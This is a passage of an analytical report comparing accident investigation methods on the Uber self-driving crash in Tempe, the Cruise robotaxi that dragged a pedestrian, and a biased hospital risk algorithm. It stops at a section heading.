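The car was a Volvo XC90 in which Uber had installed its own automated driving system. The system's sensors and software did all the driving along a mapped route. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The car was doing about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg. The table follows the system's log from that moment.

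| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | How it expected her to move |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
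| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

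The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software mispredicted where she was going. It based each prediction on an object's category and past positions. The category supplied a likely goal, so the software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it assumed they would stay where they were. Herzberg's past positions could have shown that she was moving sideways across the road, but the software discarded them whenever it changed her category. Although she was walking across the car's path the whole time, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

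The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might want to. It could predict such a crossing only if it tracked the person continuously under the same label. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers, since its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators met jaywalkers routinely. One part of the company even trained operators for them in exercises with motorised dummies, while another part had left the hazard out of the software.

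A second design decision took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the system delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

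The pause was risky, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Uber limited how hard the system could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that a car braking within these limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. The earlier failure to predict her path mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that keeps an object's past positions and allows for jaywalking. In the simulation, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and missed her. The simulation was Uber's own, however, and because the newer software also recognised her as a pedestrian, it is unclear how much each change contributed.

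The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which makes the result optimistic, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supported the finding.

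### The case against the operator

Tempe police focused on Vasquez. Stanton and colleagues report that police counted 204 times she looked down in 11.8 miles and found that a talent show was streaming on her phone. She disputed this and told investigators that she had been attending to the Uber tablet that operators used to note unusual events. The NTSB found that nobody had touched the tablet around the time of the crash and that her streaming account had been playing the show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the console.

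There is also good evidence that the operator could have prevented the death. Investigators returned to the site at night and found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's route well enough for a driver to see her. A careful driver might have missed her at first because the car was coming out of a bend, but the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would still have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to react.

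Prosecutors reached a similar view of who was to blame. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This outcome looks like a case of Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame. Vasquez was not the innocent scapegoat that the term can suggest, since she broke a rule she knew and had the means to stop the car. But the term does describe how Uber had arranged the work. The company had switched off Volvo's braking because Volvo's radar and its own used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. It had delayed its own emergency braking to avoid false alarms. In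 autumn 2017, after a new tablet made note-taking easier, it had also cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Each decision had a reason and was tolerable as long as the person behind the wheel would catch a hazard.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems because they tend to watch less closely the more reliably the system works. The NTSB considers this tendency, called *automation complacency*, well established in fields from aviation to shipping. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Complacency does not excuse watching a television show, but it makes some loss of attention likely in anyone who does this job.

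If the crash is blamed on the operator, the fix is stricter discipline, which Uber had already tried. The company banned phones at the wheel and could dismiss anyone who used one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the ban, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Operators therefore had little chance of being caught, and the threat of dismissal was unlikely to deter them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who received an award for her performance in late 2017.

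### One crash, eight methods

Stanton and colleagues did their study to help the RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, choose a method for investigating road crashes. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, but Britain had no national body to investigate these crashes as it does for air, sea and rail accidents. The government was funding a trial of new approaches through the Foundation. The study was published as a paper and as a guide for policymakers, Stanton (2019), *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, in which the diagrams are easier to read.

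Three of the methods follow events towards or away from the crash. One of them, STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting), is a timeline with one row for each person or object. It shows what was happening at the same time, such as the show playing while Herzberg stepped onto the road, but not why.

Fault tree analysis starts from the crash and works backwards through logic gates. An AND gate means all the conditions below it had to be present, and an OR gate means any one was enough. The tree for Tempe has three main branches: Herzberg crossed in the wrong place, the emergency braking did not activate, and Vasquez intervened too late. The third branch covers the phone, the duty to watch Uber's display and the lack of a warning. The phone has its own branches for the eight-hour shifts, working alone and complacency about the automation. The tree therefore includes working conditions, even though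 fault trees, which date from the early 1960s, have a reputation for narrowness.

The tree's logic is less convincing. Stanton and colleagues used only AND gates, on the grounds that the tree represents a real event. Read literally, the gates mean that Herzberg would not have crossed there if the signs forbidding it had been lit, and that Vasquez would not have watched television on a shorter shift. Both are possible, but there is no evidence for either. An analyst who only suspects that a condition mattered cannot show that doubt in a tree like this.

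A bow-tie diagram puts a hazard in the middle, with threats and preventive defences on the left and recovery measures and consequences on the right. In the diagram of this crash, the hazard is "failure to detect pedestrian", and the six threats include the disabled Volvo system and the distracted driver. That is the wrong hazard for the software. According to the car's log, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to predict her path, so improving detection would have been the wrong repair.

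The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is based on the idea that all work varies a little and that accidents happen when ordinary variations combine badly. The analysis divides the drive into 13 functions, such as "monitor driving environment" and "warn driver", and finds that seven did not work as safe operation required. It includes little about how the functions affected one another, although that is the main point of the method.

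In EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), analysts draw separate networks of tasks, information, and interacting people and devices, then mark the weak points. For Tempe, they marked 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information, and 5 of 19 people and devices. One of the weak tasks was monitoring the driver's alertness, which the car did not do. None of the other seven analyses includes this task.

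The HFACS analysis included too many tasks for one driver, the disabled braking, and Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its test programme. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross as an "unsafe act", which fits badly because nobody at Uber supervised or managed her.

The AcciMap analysis covers far more. Its Actor Map has 19 actors, including 13 people or organisations and six objects such as the bicycle and the road signs. The AcciMap links 39 decisions, actions and events on eight levels, two more than usual because the analysts added national committees and international influences. It begins well before the crash, when California required permits for test cars, Uber disputed that it needed them, and the state revoked its registrations. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test there, probably hoping for investment. Companies were also competing to be first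 with a fully autonomous car, and there was no international standard for testing one.

The CAST analysis also covers governments and standards bodies. It adds that Volvo let Uber switch off the safety system and that police had not stopped Herzberg, an intoxicated pedestrian. Her blood contained methamphetamine, which the NTSB thought might explain why she crossed in front of an approaching car. The analysis concludes that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback.

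Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level up to government. But the fault tree and HFACS had already identified the disabled braking and the demands on the operator, the two factors most likely to change what Uber did next. The broader methods mainly added factors outside the company, including the missing rules, the role of standards bodies, and Arizona's decision to welcome a programme that California had turned away.

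### Weaknesses of the comparison

Stanton and colleagues relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report and news stories, and some of what they put into the diagrams was wrong or doubtful. They describe the road as unlit, but an officer driving the same car on a later night could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet. They say she was taking a direct route to a homeless shelter, but the NTSB could not establish how she had reached the central reservation. They also say that SAE, the engineers' association that defines the levels of driving automation, had no standard for road tests. SAE had published guidelines in March 2015 that included advice on training and overseeing operators. These were voluntary and set no performance criteria, so there was a gap, but a new document would not necessarily have filled it.

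A more serious error in the AcciMap is that it treats two separate braking problems as one. It shows that when the computer determined that emergency braking was necessary, the Volvo system could not respond because Uber had disabled it. But Uber's own software could brake the car, and its designers had programmed it to wait. An engineer who relied on the diagram would switch the Volvo system back on and might leave the delay in place.

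Other facts are missing from all eight analyses because they emerged only from the full investigation:

- The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the category.
- It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It held back emergency braking for a second, and would not brake hard merely to soften an impact.
- Supervisors had footage of the operators and rarely looked at it.
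- Uber's test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in the field.

Stanton warned that details might change but thought this unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. That is reasonable for some criteria, such as whether a method has a place for regulators, but the findings do depend on the details. The unwatched footage is a clear example of missing feedback. So is the one-second pause, when the software had detected an emergency without alerting the operator, who was still unaware of it. With these facts, a CAST analyst could hardly have concluded that feedback was a minor issue.

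The study is also a weak test of CAST because it does not examine why each controller's actions made sense to them, which is the method's central question. The published analysis instead attaches labels such as "missing control action" to each level of the system. Vasquez's supervisors appear in the diagram, but the analysis does not examine what they thought the cameras were for. (The Actor Map leaves the supervisors out altogether.) It would have been hard to do better without interviews, so the study's weaknesses may reflect the limited evidence more than the method.

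Three of the researchers (Stanton, Salmon and Guy Walker) rated the eight methods themselves on four sets of criteria, and rated AcciMap best overall. Two of the four sets come from Rasmussen, whose framework is also the basis of AcciMap: his list of system levels and his seven principles of how accidents happen, of which AcciMap met six. Stanton and colleagues admit that this is "perhaps no surprise". To their credit, they did not rate EAST best, although Stanton had helped to develop it.

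Some of the ratings are also odd. The researchers call reliability and validity arguably the most important methodological criteria, and on both they rated the evidence "high" for fault trees and "medium" for AcciMap. They did not rate CAST on either. They write that STEP does not represent workplace, management, regulatory or government factors, yet they imply in their summary that it covers four of the six system levels. There were only three raters, all from the same research circle, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the scores.

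Finally, the same team carried out all eight analyses, so what they learned from one could have influenced the next. This may explain much of the overlap between the diagrams. A stricter test would give each method to a separate team and compare their recommendations. Here the researchers drew up a full list of recommendations only for the AcciMap.

### The AcciMap's recommendations and the NTSB's

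Six of that list's 21 entries repeat others. The same two calls for new standards, one for vehicle automation and one for road testing, appear under both international influences and national committees. Three proposals for laws or permits appear again one level down as proposals to enforce them. The advice to divide the work between two drivers, so that one always watches the road, also appears twice. Without the repetitions there are 15 recommendations, or 13 if a standard and a law on the same subject count as one. Filling in every level of a diagram naturally produces repetition, which makes a list look more thorough than it is.

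Nearly all of these lessons go beyond the case against the operator. Only the advice to put phones in the glovebox before driving addresses what Vasquez did. The official report is a harder comparison because it also looked beyond her actions. The NTSB named as the *probable cause* Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because of her phone. But it also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

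Read alone, the probable cause is a single-cause explanation much like the prosecutors'. But the investigators also made six recommendations, none of them about the conduct of operators. In two, they asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make developers submit safety reports and to evaluate those reports. In two more, they asked Arizona to require an application before testing and to have experts review it. They also asked an association of state vehicle authorities to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building a safety management system. Investigators can evidently name one main cause and still direct every remedy elsewhere, although newspapers and courts may notice only the cause.

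The table compares the main lessons. The official report lists many of them as findings rather than recommendations, largely because Uber had already acted on them when it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Lesson | Among the AcciMap's 21? | In the NTSB's report? | Position in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers need a permit before testing on roads | Yes | Recommendation | Not required in Arizona |
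| A federal agency reviews developers' safety plans | Not specifically | Recommendation | Reports still voluntary |
| Uber manages risk systematically | Partly, as separate analyses of risk, tasks and workload | Recommendation | Begun, with completion expected by 2024 |
| Two people in the car | Yes | Finding | Done |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | Yes | Finding | Done |
| A camera system alerts inattentive operators and their supervisors | No | Finding, and part of a recommendation | Done |
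| Software keeps past positions and allows for jaywalking | No | Finding | Done |
| Emergency braking without the pause, even if only to soften an impact | No | Finding | Done |
| The central reservation no longer invites people to cross | Yes, by fencing | Described only | City replaced the brick path with rocks |
| Dual controls; phones in the glovebox | Yes | No | No change reported |

The official report omits few of the AcciMap's lessons entirely. One it does omit is dual controls, which would let the second person brake as well as take notes, a sensible improvement on Uber's old two-person crew. Putting phones in the glovebox is a cheap way to address the immediate distraction, but unless someone checks, it relies on the same person who ignored the ban. The AcciMap also includes the dispute over permits in California and the competition between companies, which are not among the NTSB's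 findings. These help to explain why the tests took place in Arizona, but none of the 21 recommendations addresses commercial pressure, so this part of the diagram provides background without a lesson.

The gaps in the study's list of recommendations have two explanations. One is missing information, since nobody could recommend keeping an object's past positions without knowing that the software discarded them. The other is that some findings did not lead to recommendations. The AcciMap has a box stating that the system did not alert the driver to obstacles, but the study does not recommend an alert. The EAST analysis found that the car did not monitor the driver's alertness, but the list does not address this either. Following the rule that every changeable factor should get its own recommendation would have caught the first omission, and combining the results of the eight methods would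 have caught the second. The list also lacks what was probably the most useful single change to the operator's job, Uber's new system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. This system deals with both the inattention and the unwatched footage.

Even the correct recommendations were not precise enough. "Leave safety systems intact" is good advice, but Uber had switched off the Volvo system because it conflicted with Uber's own. To turn it back on, engineers had to change the frequency of Uber's radars and agree with Volvo on which system would have priority when both commanded the brakes. Someone who knew only that the braking was off might have restored it without these changes and created a new hazard.

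The official report also has weak links in its argument. The NTSB cites Uber's patchy drug testing as evidence of an inadequate safety culture, but it also concludes that operator impairment played no part in the crash. The lapse reflects how Uber treated its own rules but doesn't help explain why Herzberg died. The evidence on oversight is much stronger because it concerns the operator's phone use, which led to the crash and which supervisors could have seen on their own recordings.

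Governments applied the lessons unevenly. In November 2019 a developer could still test in Arizona just as Uber had, with one operator and no application. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had published guidance in July 2018, before either the study or the final report appeared. Officials there told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Under it, developers who want to test above 25 mph must put a second person in the car or give a single operator enhanced training. The permit is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had obtained one and were using two operators.

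## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, the robotaxi had no operator inside to blame. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), first blamed the driver of the other car. Later explanations focused on a piece of software and on Cruise's own executives.

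Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and released in a single filing (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told its regulators. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

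### What the robotaxi did

At 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. It carried her on its bonnet and roof and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and its driver fled.

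According to Exponent, she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The software sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, too late to slow the car by more than 0.5 mph. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again 0.05 seconds later and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped for good only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have driven up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

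Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision according to what they had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it was. The cars would make an emergency stop in the more serious cases, including a frontal impact with a person, but could pull over after a side impact. The software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to decide where the impact had occurred. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Even after a side impact, the robotaxi had no need to move because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

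Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It also found that the software treated anything the car hit, other than a vehicle, as a pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, writes that the car "essentially forgot" that it had hit a pedestrian. That describes the tracking well, but recognising her as a person would not have kept the car still. The car moved because the software had her position wrong and Cruise allowed a car to drive on by itself after a side impact with a person.

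It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but Exponent's own figures suggest that it could have. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's impact would have been just early enough, so the robotaxi had about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have needed longer, but the robotaxi's software was already tracking the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. It checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own. Koopman adds that the robotaxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

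### Three explanations

Cruise first blamed the hit-and-run driver of the Nissan. This was true, in that the robotaxi would not have hit the pedestrian without the Nissan's collision, but it gave Cruise nothing to fix. Cruise staff also told reporters that the robotaxi had stopped completely right after the impact, and they kept saying so for hours after colleagues had learned that it moved again.

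The second explanation was a software fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November with the federal vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, covered the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems. According to the report, the software could make a car pull over in some collisions when it should stay where it was. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The remedy was a software update, and Cruise said that with it the robotaxi "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the official form filed five days later, lists the cause of the defect as "NR" (not reported).

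The report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains a different event, the breakdown in Cruise's relations with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its recommendations include new leaders, a smaller crisis team and senior approval of every accident report.

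The recall and the law firm's report can both be right, because the recall concerns the car and the report concerns Cruise's disclosures. Quinn Emanuel left Cruise's safety processes out of its review, and Exponent did not examine the company's overall safety systems or culture, so neither explains why Cruise let a car that had hit a person move before anyone had looked at the scene.

### A CAST reconstruction

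The following original reconstruction applies CAST to Cruise's filings and Koopman's two papers, none of which uses the method. The loss is the woman's injuries, and the hazard is a car that moves while someone may be underneath it. One safety constraint is that after hitting a person, a car must not move until somebody knows where that person is. Another is that if such a car does move, the people who can stop the fleet must find out quickly.

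| Controller | Safety responsibility | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi's software | Keep the car still when moving could hurt someone | The person is beside the car, which is not yet in the outermost lane | The person's position under the car; a correct map |
| Remote assistants | Guide the car when it asks for help; raise the alarm | Unclear; Cruise's records say they classed the collision as minor | A request that reached them before the car moved |
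| Engineers | Decide when a car may move after a collision | Leaving the traffic lane reduces risk, and the car can tell a frontal impact from a side impact | Tests with a person low in front of the car, as far as the public record shows |
| Executives | Decide whether the fleet keeps driving and what regulators learn | The Nissan's driver caused the accident, and the video will tell regulators the rest | Accounts from staff at the scene and in Arizona; reports on how the briefings had gone |
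| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Grant, limit or suspend permits | The robotaxi hit the woman and stopped | A clear statement that it had moved again |
| NHTSA | Investigate defects and oversee recalls | The same, until it reviewed the full video | Any mention of the dragging in Cruise's first two written reports |

**The software's mistaken process model** came partly from blind spots, but the software also did not use some of the feedback it had. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The front wheel had triggered the anti-lock brakes as it ran over her, and a wheel later spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. From these signs together, a human driver would have known that something was badly wrong. Exponent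 writes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

The remote assistants were contractors in Arizona who could advise a car but not steer it. They did not monitor the driving continuously and intervened only when a car sent a request for help. This car sent one but started to pull over before getting a response. The assistants connected within about five seconds, when the car was already moving. According to an interviewer's notes, one of them saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and another saw the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

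A different explanation for the movement appears in notes for Cruise's first meeting with NHTSA, according to which the design permitted the car to pull over because remote assistance had classed the collision as minor. This is hard to believe because nobody in Arizona could have classified the collision in the 0.05 seconds before the car set off again. A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

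The engineers had a sensible reason to make cars pull over, since a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman describes dozens of complaints from San Francisco's emergency services about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. He suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to have its cars clear the lane immediately. That is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because Cruise redacted so much of Exponent's discussion of the design. After the crash, Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The company then spent about three weeks reviewing past drives and running simulations to find out when the problem could recur. It is unclear whether Cruise had done any similar analysis before the crash.

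Cruise's executives spent the first night correcting news stories that left out the Nissan. They probably did not know about the dragging at first, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. The full video became available at 2:14 a.m., but nobody was notified until 6:28. At 3:45 an engineer who had looked at data from the Arizona centre told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meeting with regulators that morning.

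Missing information is a weaker explanation for the executives' silence after that. Cruise usually played a video of an accident and waited for questions, and its staff planned to do the same here. In their notes for the NHTSA meeting, they called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it in the meeting. Later that day, the engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Driverless cars with the same software therefore stayed on the road for another three weeks.

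The regulators depended on what Cruise showed or told them. During the NHTSA meeting the video kept freezing, and at one point the presenter paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who attended say Cruise played the full version, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not determine which account was correct. Cruise told the CPUC about the crash by telephone and did not mention the second movement.

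That afternoon, San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the video without interruptions and immediately asked why the car had moved with a woman underneath it. These officials had no authority over robotaxis. The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about three hours after their meeting, but left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, senior staff approved it, and the second repeated the omission.

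Looking at the whole structure reveals the same weakness in the car and the company. Checks on them worked only if the car paused or the company volunteered information, but Cruise's cars could act before remote assistants replied, and its staff left regulators to discover the dragging for themselves. The recall and the law firm's report each deal with one of these problems, so neither shows what they have in common.

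The reconstruction cannot go much higher than Cruise's own management. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm's report contains nothing about internal discussions at GM, Cruise's parent company, although GM was also the firm's client. Cruise was planning to expand to other cities at the time, but the published documents do not show whether pressure from GM affected how Cruise designed or released its software.

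### The added lessons

In the table, "documented" means the public record shows the gap that a lesson would close, and "inferred" means the record makes the gap likely but doesn't establish it.

| Lesson | Who must act | Already in the recall or the law firm's report? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a collision that may involve a person, the car stays still until someone has established where the person is | Engineers | Only for collisions like this one, as far as the recall shows | Documented |
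| Remote assistants call the emergency services whenever someone may be hurt | Remote assistants and their managers | No | Documented |
| Cars slow down for people in a crosswalk and react to a crash in the next lane | Engineers | No | Documented |
| After a serious injury, the fleet stops until the company understands what the car did | Executives | No | Documented |
| Remote assistants and staff at the scene report directly to the crisis team | Executives | Law firm's report | Documented |
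| Accident reports cover everything the car did, and a senior engineer and a lawyer approve them | Executives | Law firm's report | Documented |
| Regulators receive the full video and vehicle data automatically | DMV, CPUC and NHTSA | No | Inferred |
| Officials specify when a robotaxi may block a lane | City and state authorities | No | Inferred |

Two of the lessons, including the one on accurate accident reports, were already in the law firm's report, so they are new only compared with the recall. It is unclear how much the first lesson adds to the recall, because Cruise did not publish exactly what its update changed. If the update only helps the software tell a frontal impact from a side impact, a car could still drive off after a genuine side impact with someone's leg caught under a wheel. If it keeps the car still after every collision with a person, it already covers much of the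 first lesson. A human check would still be useful when the software does not detect that the car has hit someone.

A car that stays still may block an ambulance or cause another collision. But the rule would apply only when the car may have hit a person, and Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified even under public pressure to keep traffic moving. He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. After the Tempe crash, nobody can assume that a safety driver will watch the road for hours. But noticing that the car has just run someone over takes much less vigilance, so a safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging even if the first impact was unavoidable.

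Koopman's papers contain all four of the documented lessons that go beyond the recall and the law firm's report, and he reached them without CAST. An experienced safety engineer with the same evidence may not need the method. The lessons CAST adds here are mostly about government, as AcciMap's were in Tempe, and the evidence for them is weaker. A regulator that receives the full video automatically may still overlook what matters in it. A clearer policy on blocked lanes would have helped only if complaints about blocked lanes influenced Cruise's design.

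### Suspension, penalties and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Quinn Emanuel attributes the suspension to a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman also thinks Cruise's poor disclosure mattered more than the crash. But one of the DMV's two grounds was that Cruise's cars might not respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian. More openness would probably have helped Cruise but might not have prevented the suspension.

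Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff. In January 2024 Cruise accepted all of the law firm's recommendations and announced the new post of chief safety officer. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

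The official penalties were much smaller and concerned what Cruise had disclosed. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case and $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's. That November it also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's account of good intentions and bad judgement, although the law firm had described its findings as provisional.

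GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had lost its permits and more than a year of driverless service in California because of the crash, but the crash was not the only reason GM ended funding. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, so its software update and new reporting rules were never tested under the conditions that had made them necessary.

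## The hospital algorithm that underrated the needs of Black patients

In October 2019, researchers reported that software many US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The software worked as its developers had designed it. Unlike the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, this incident had no single moment of harm, and the problem was visible only in statistics.

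The case allows an unusually direct comparison between single-cause and multi-causal analysis. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) identified one main cause and tested a fix for it. In 2025 Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, published a CAST analysis of the same incident.

### How the hospital chose patients

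High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and better coordination between providers. This help is expensive, so hospitals have to choose who gets it. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, using data that included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs but not race. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the manufacturer, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* lists it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

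The hospital in the study used two cut-offs. The algorithm automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information from the patients' records and decided whether the programme would help them.

People seem to have had a large influence on who was enrolled, although Walsh and Schulker write that the hospital enrolled the top group automatically. Only 1.3 percent of the yearly patient records in the study show an enrolment, so more than half of the patients in the top 3 percent cannot have joined in a given year. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that enrolment largely reflected how doctors responded to the scores, along with administrative factors such as where a patient's doctor practised.

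### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, data that outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally sick.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements matter because, unlike a count of conditions, they don't depend on how readily doctors diagnose illness, although patients still have to turn up for the tests.

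The cause was the *label*, the quantity that a model learns to predict. The hospital wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the model to predict the next year's medical costs. Sicker people usually cost more, which makes cost seem a reasonable stand-in for need, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to unequal treatment by doctors and mistrust. Because less money went on their care, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

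A common test of fairness would have missed this. A score is *calibrated* across two groups if members of both groups with the same score have the same average outcome. The algorithm roughly passed this test when the outcome was cost. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The algorithm failed when the outcome was illness. Government Technology reported that UnitedHealth responded to the study by calling the model "highly predictive of cost", which was true, but the bias arose because the model predicted cost rather than illness.

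### How far a different label helped

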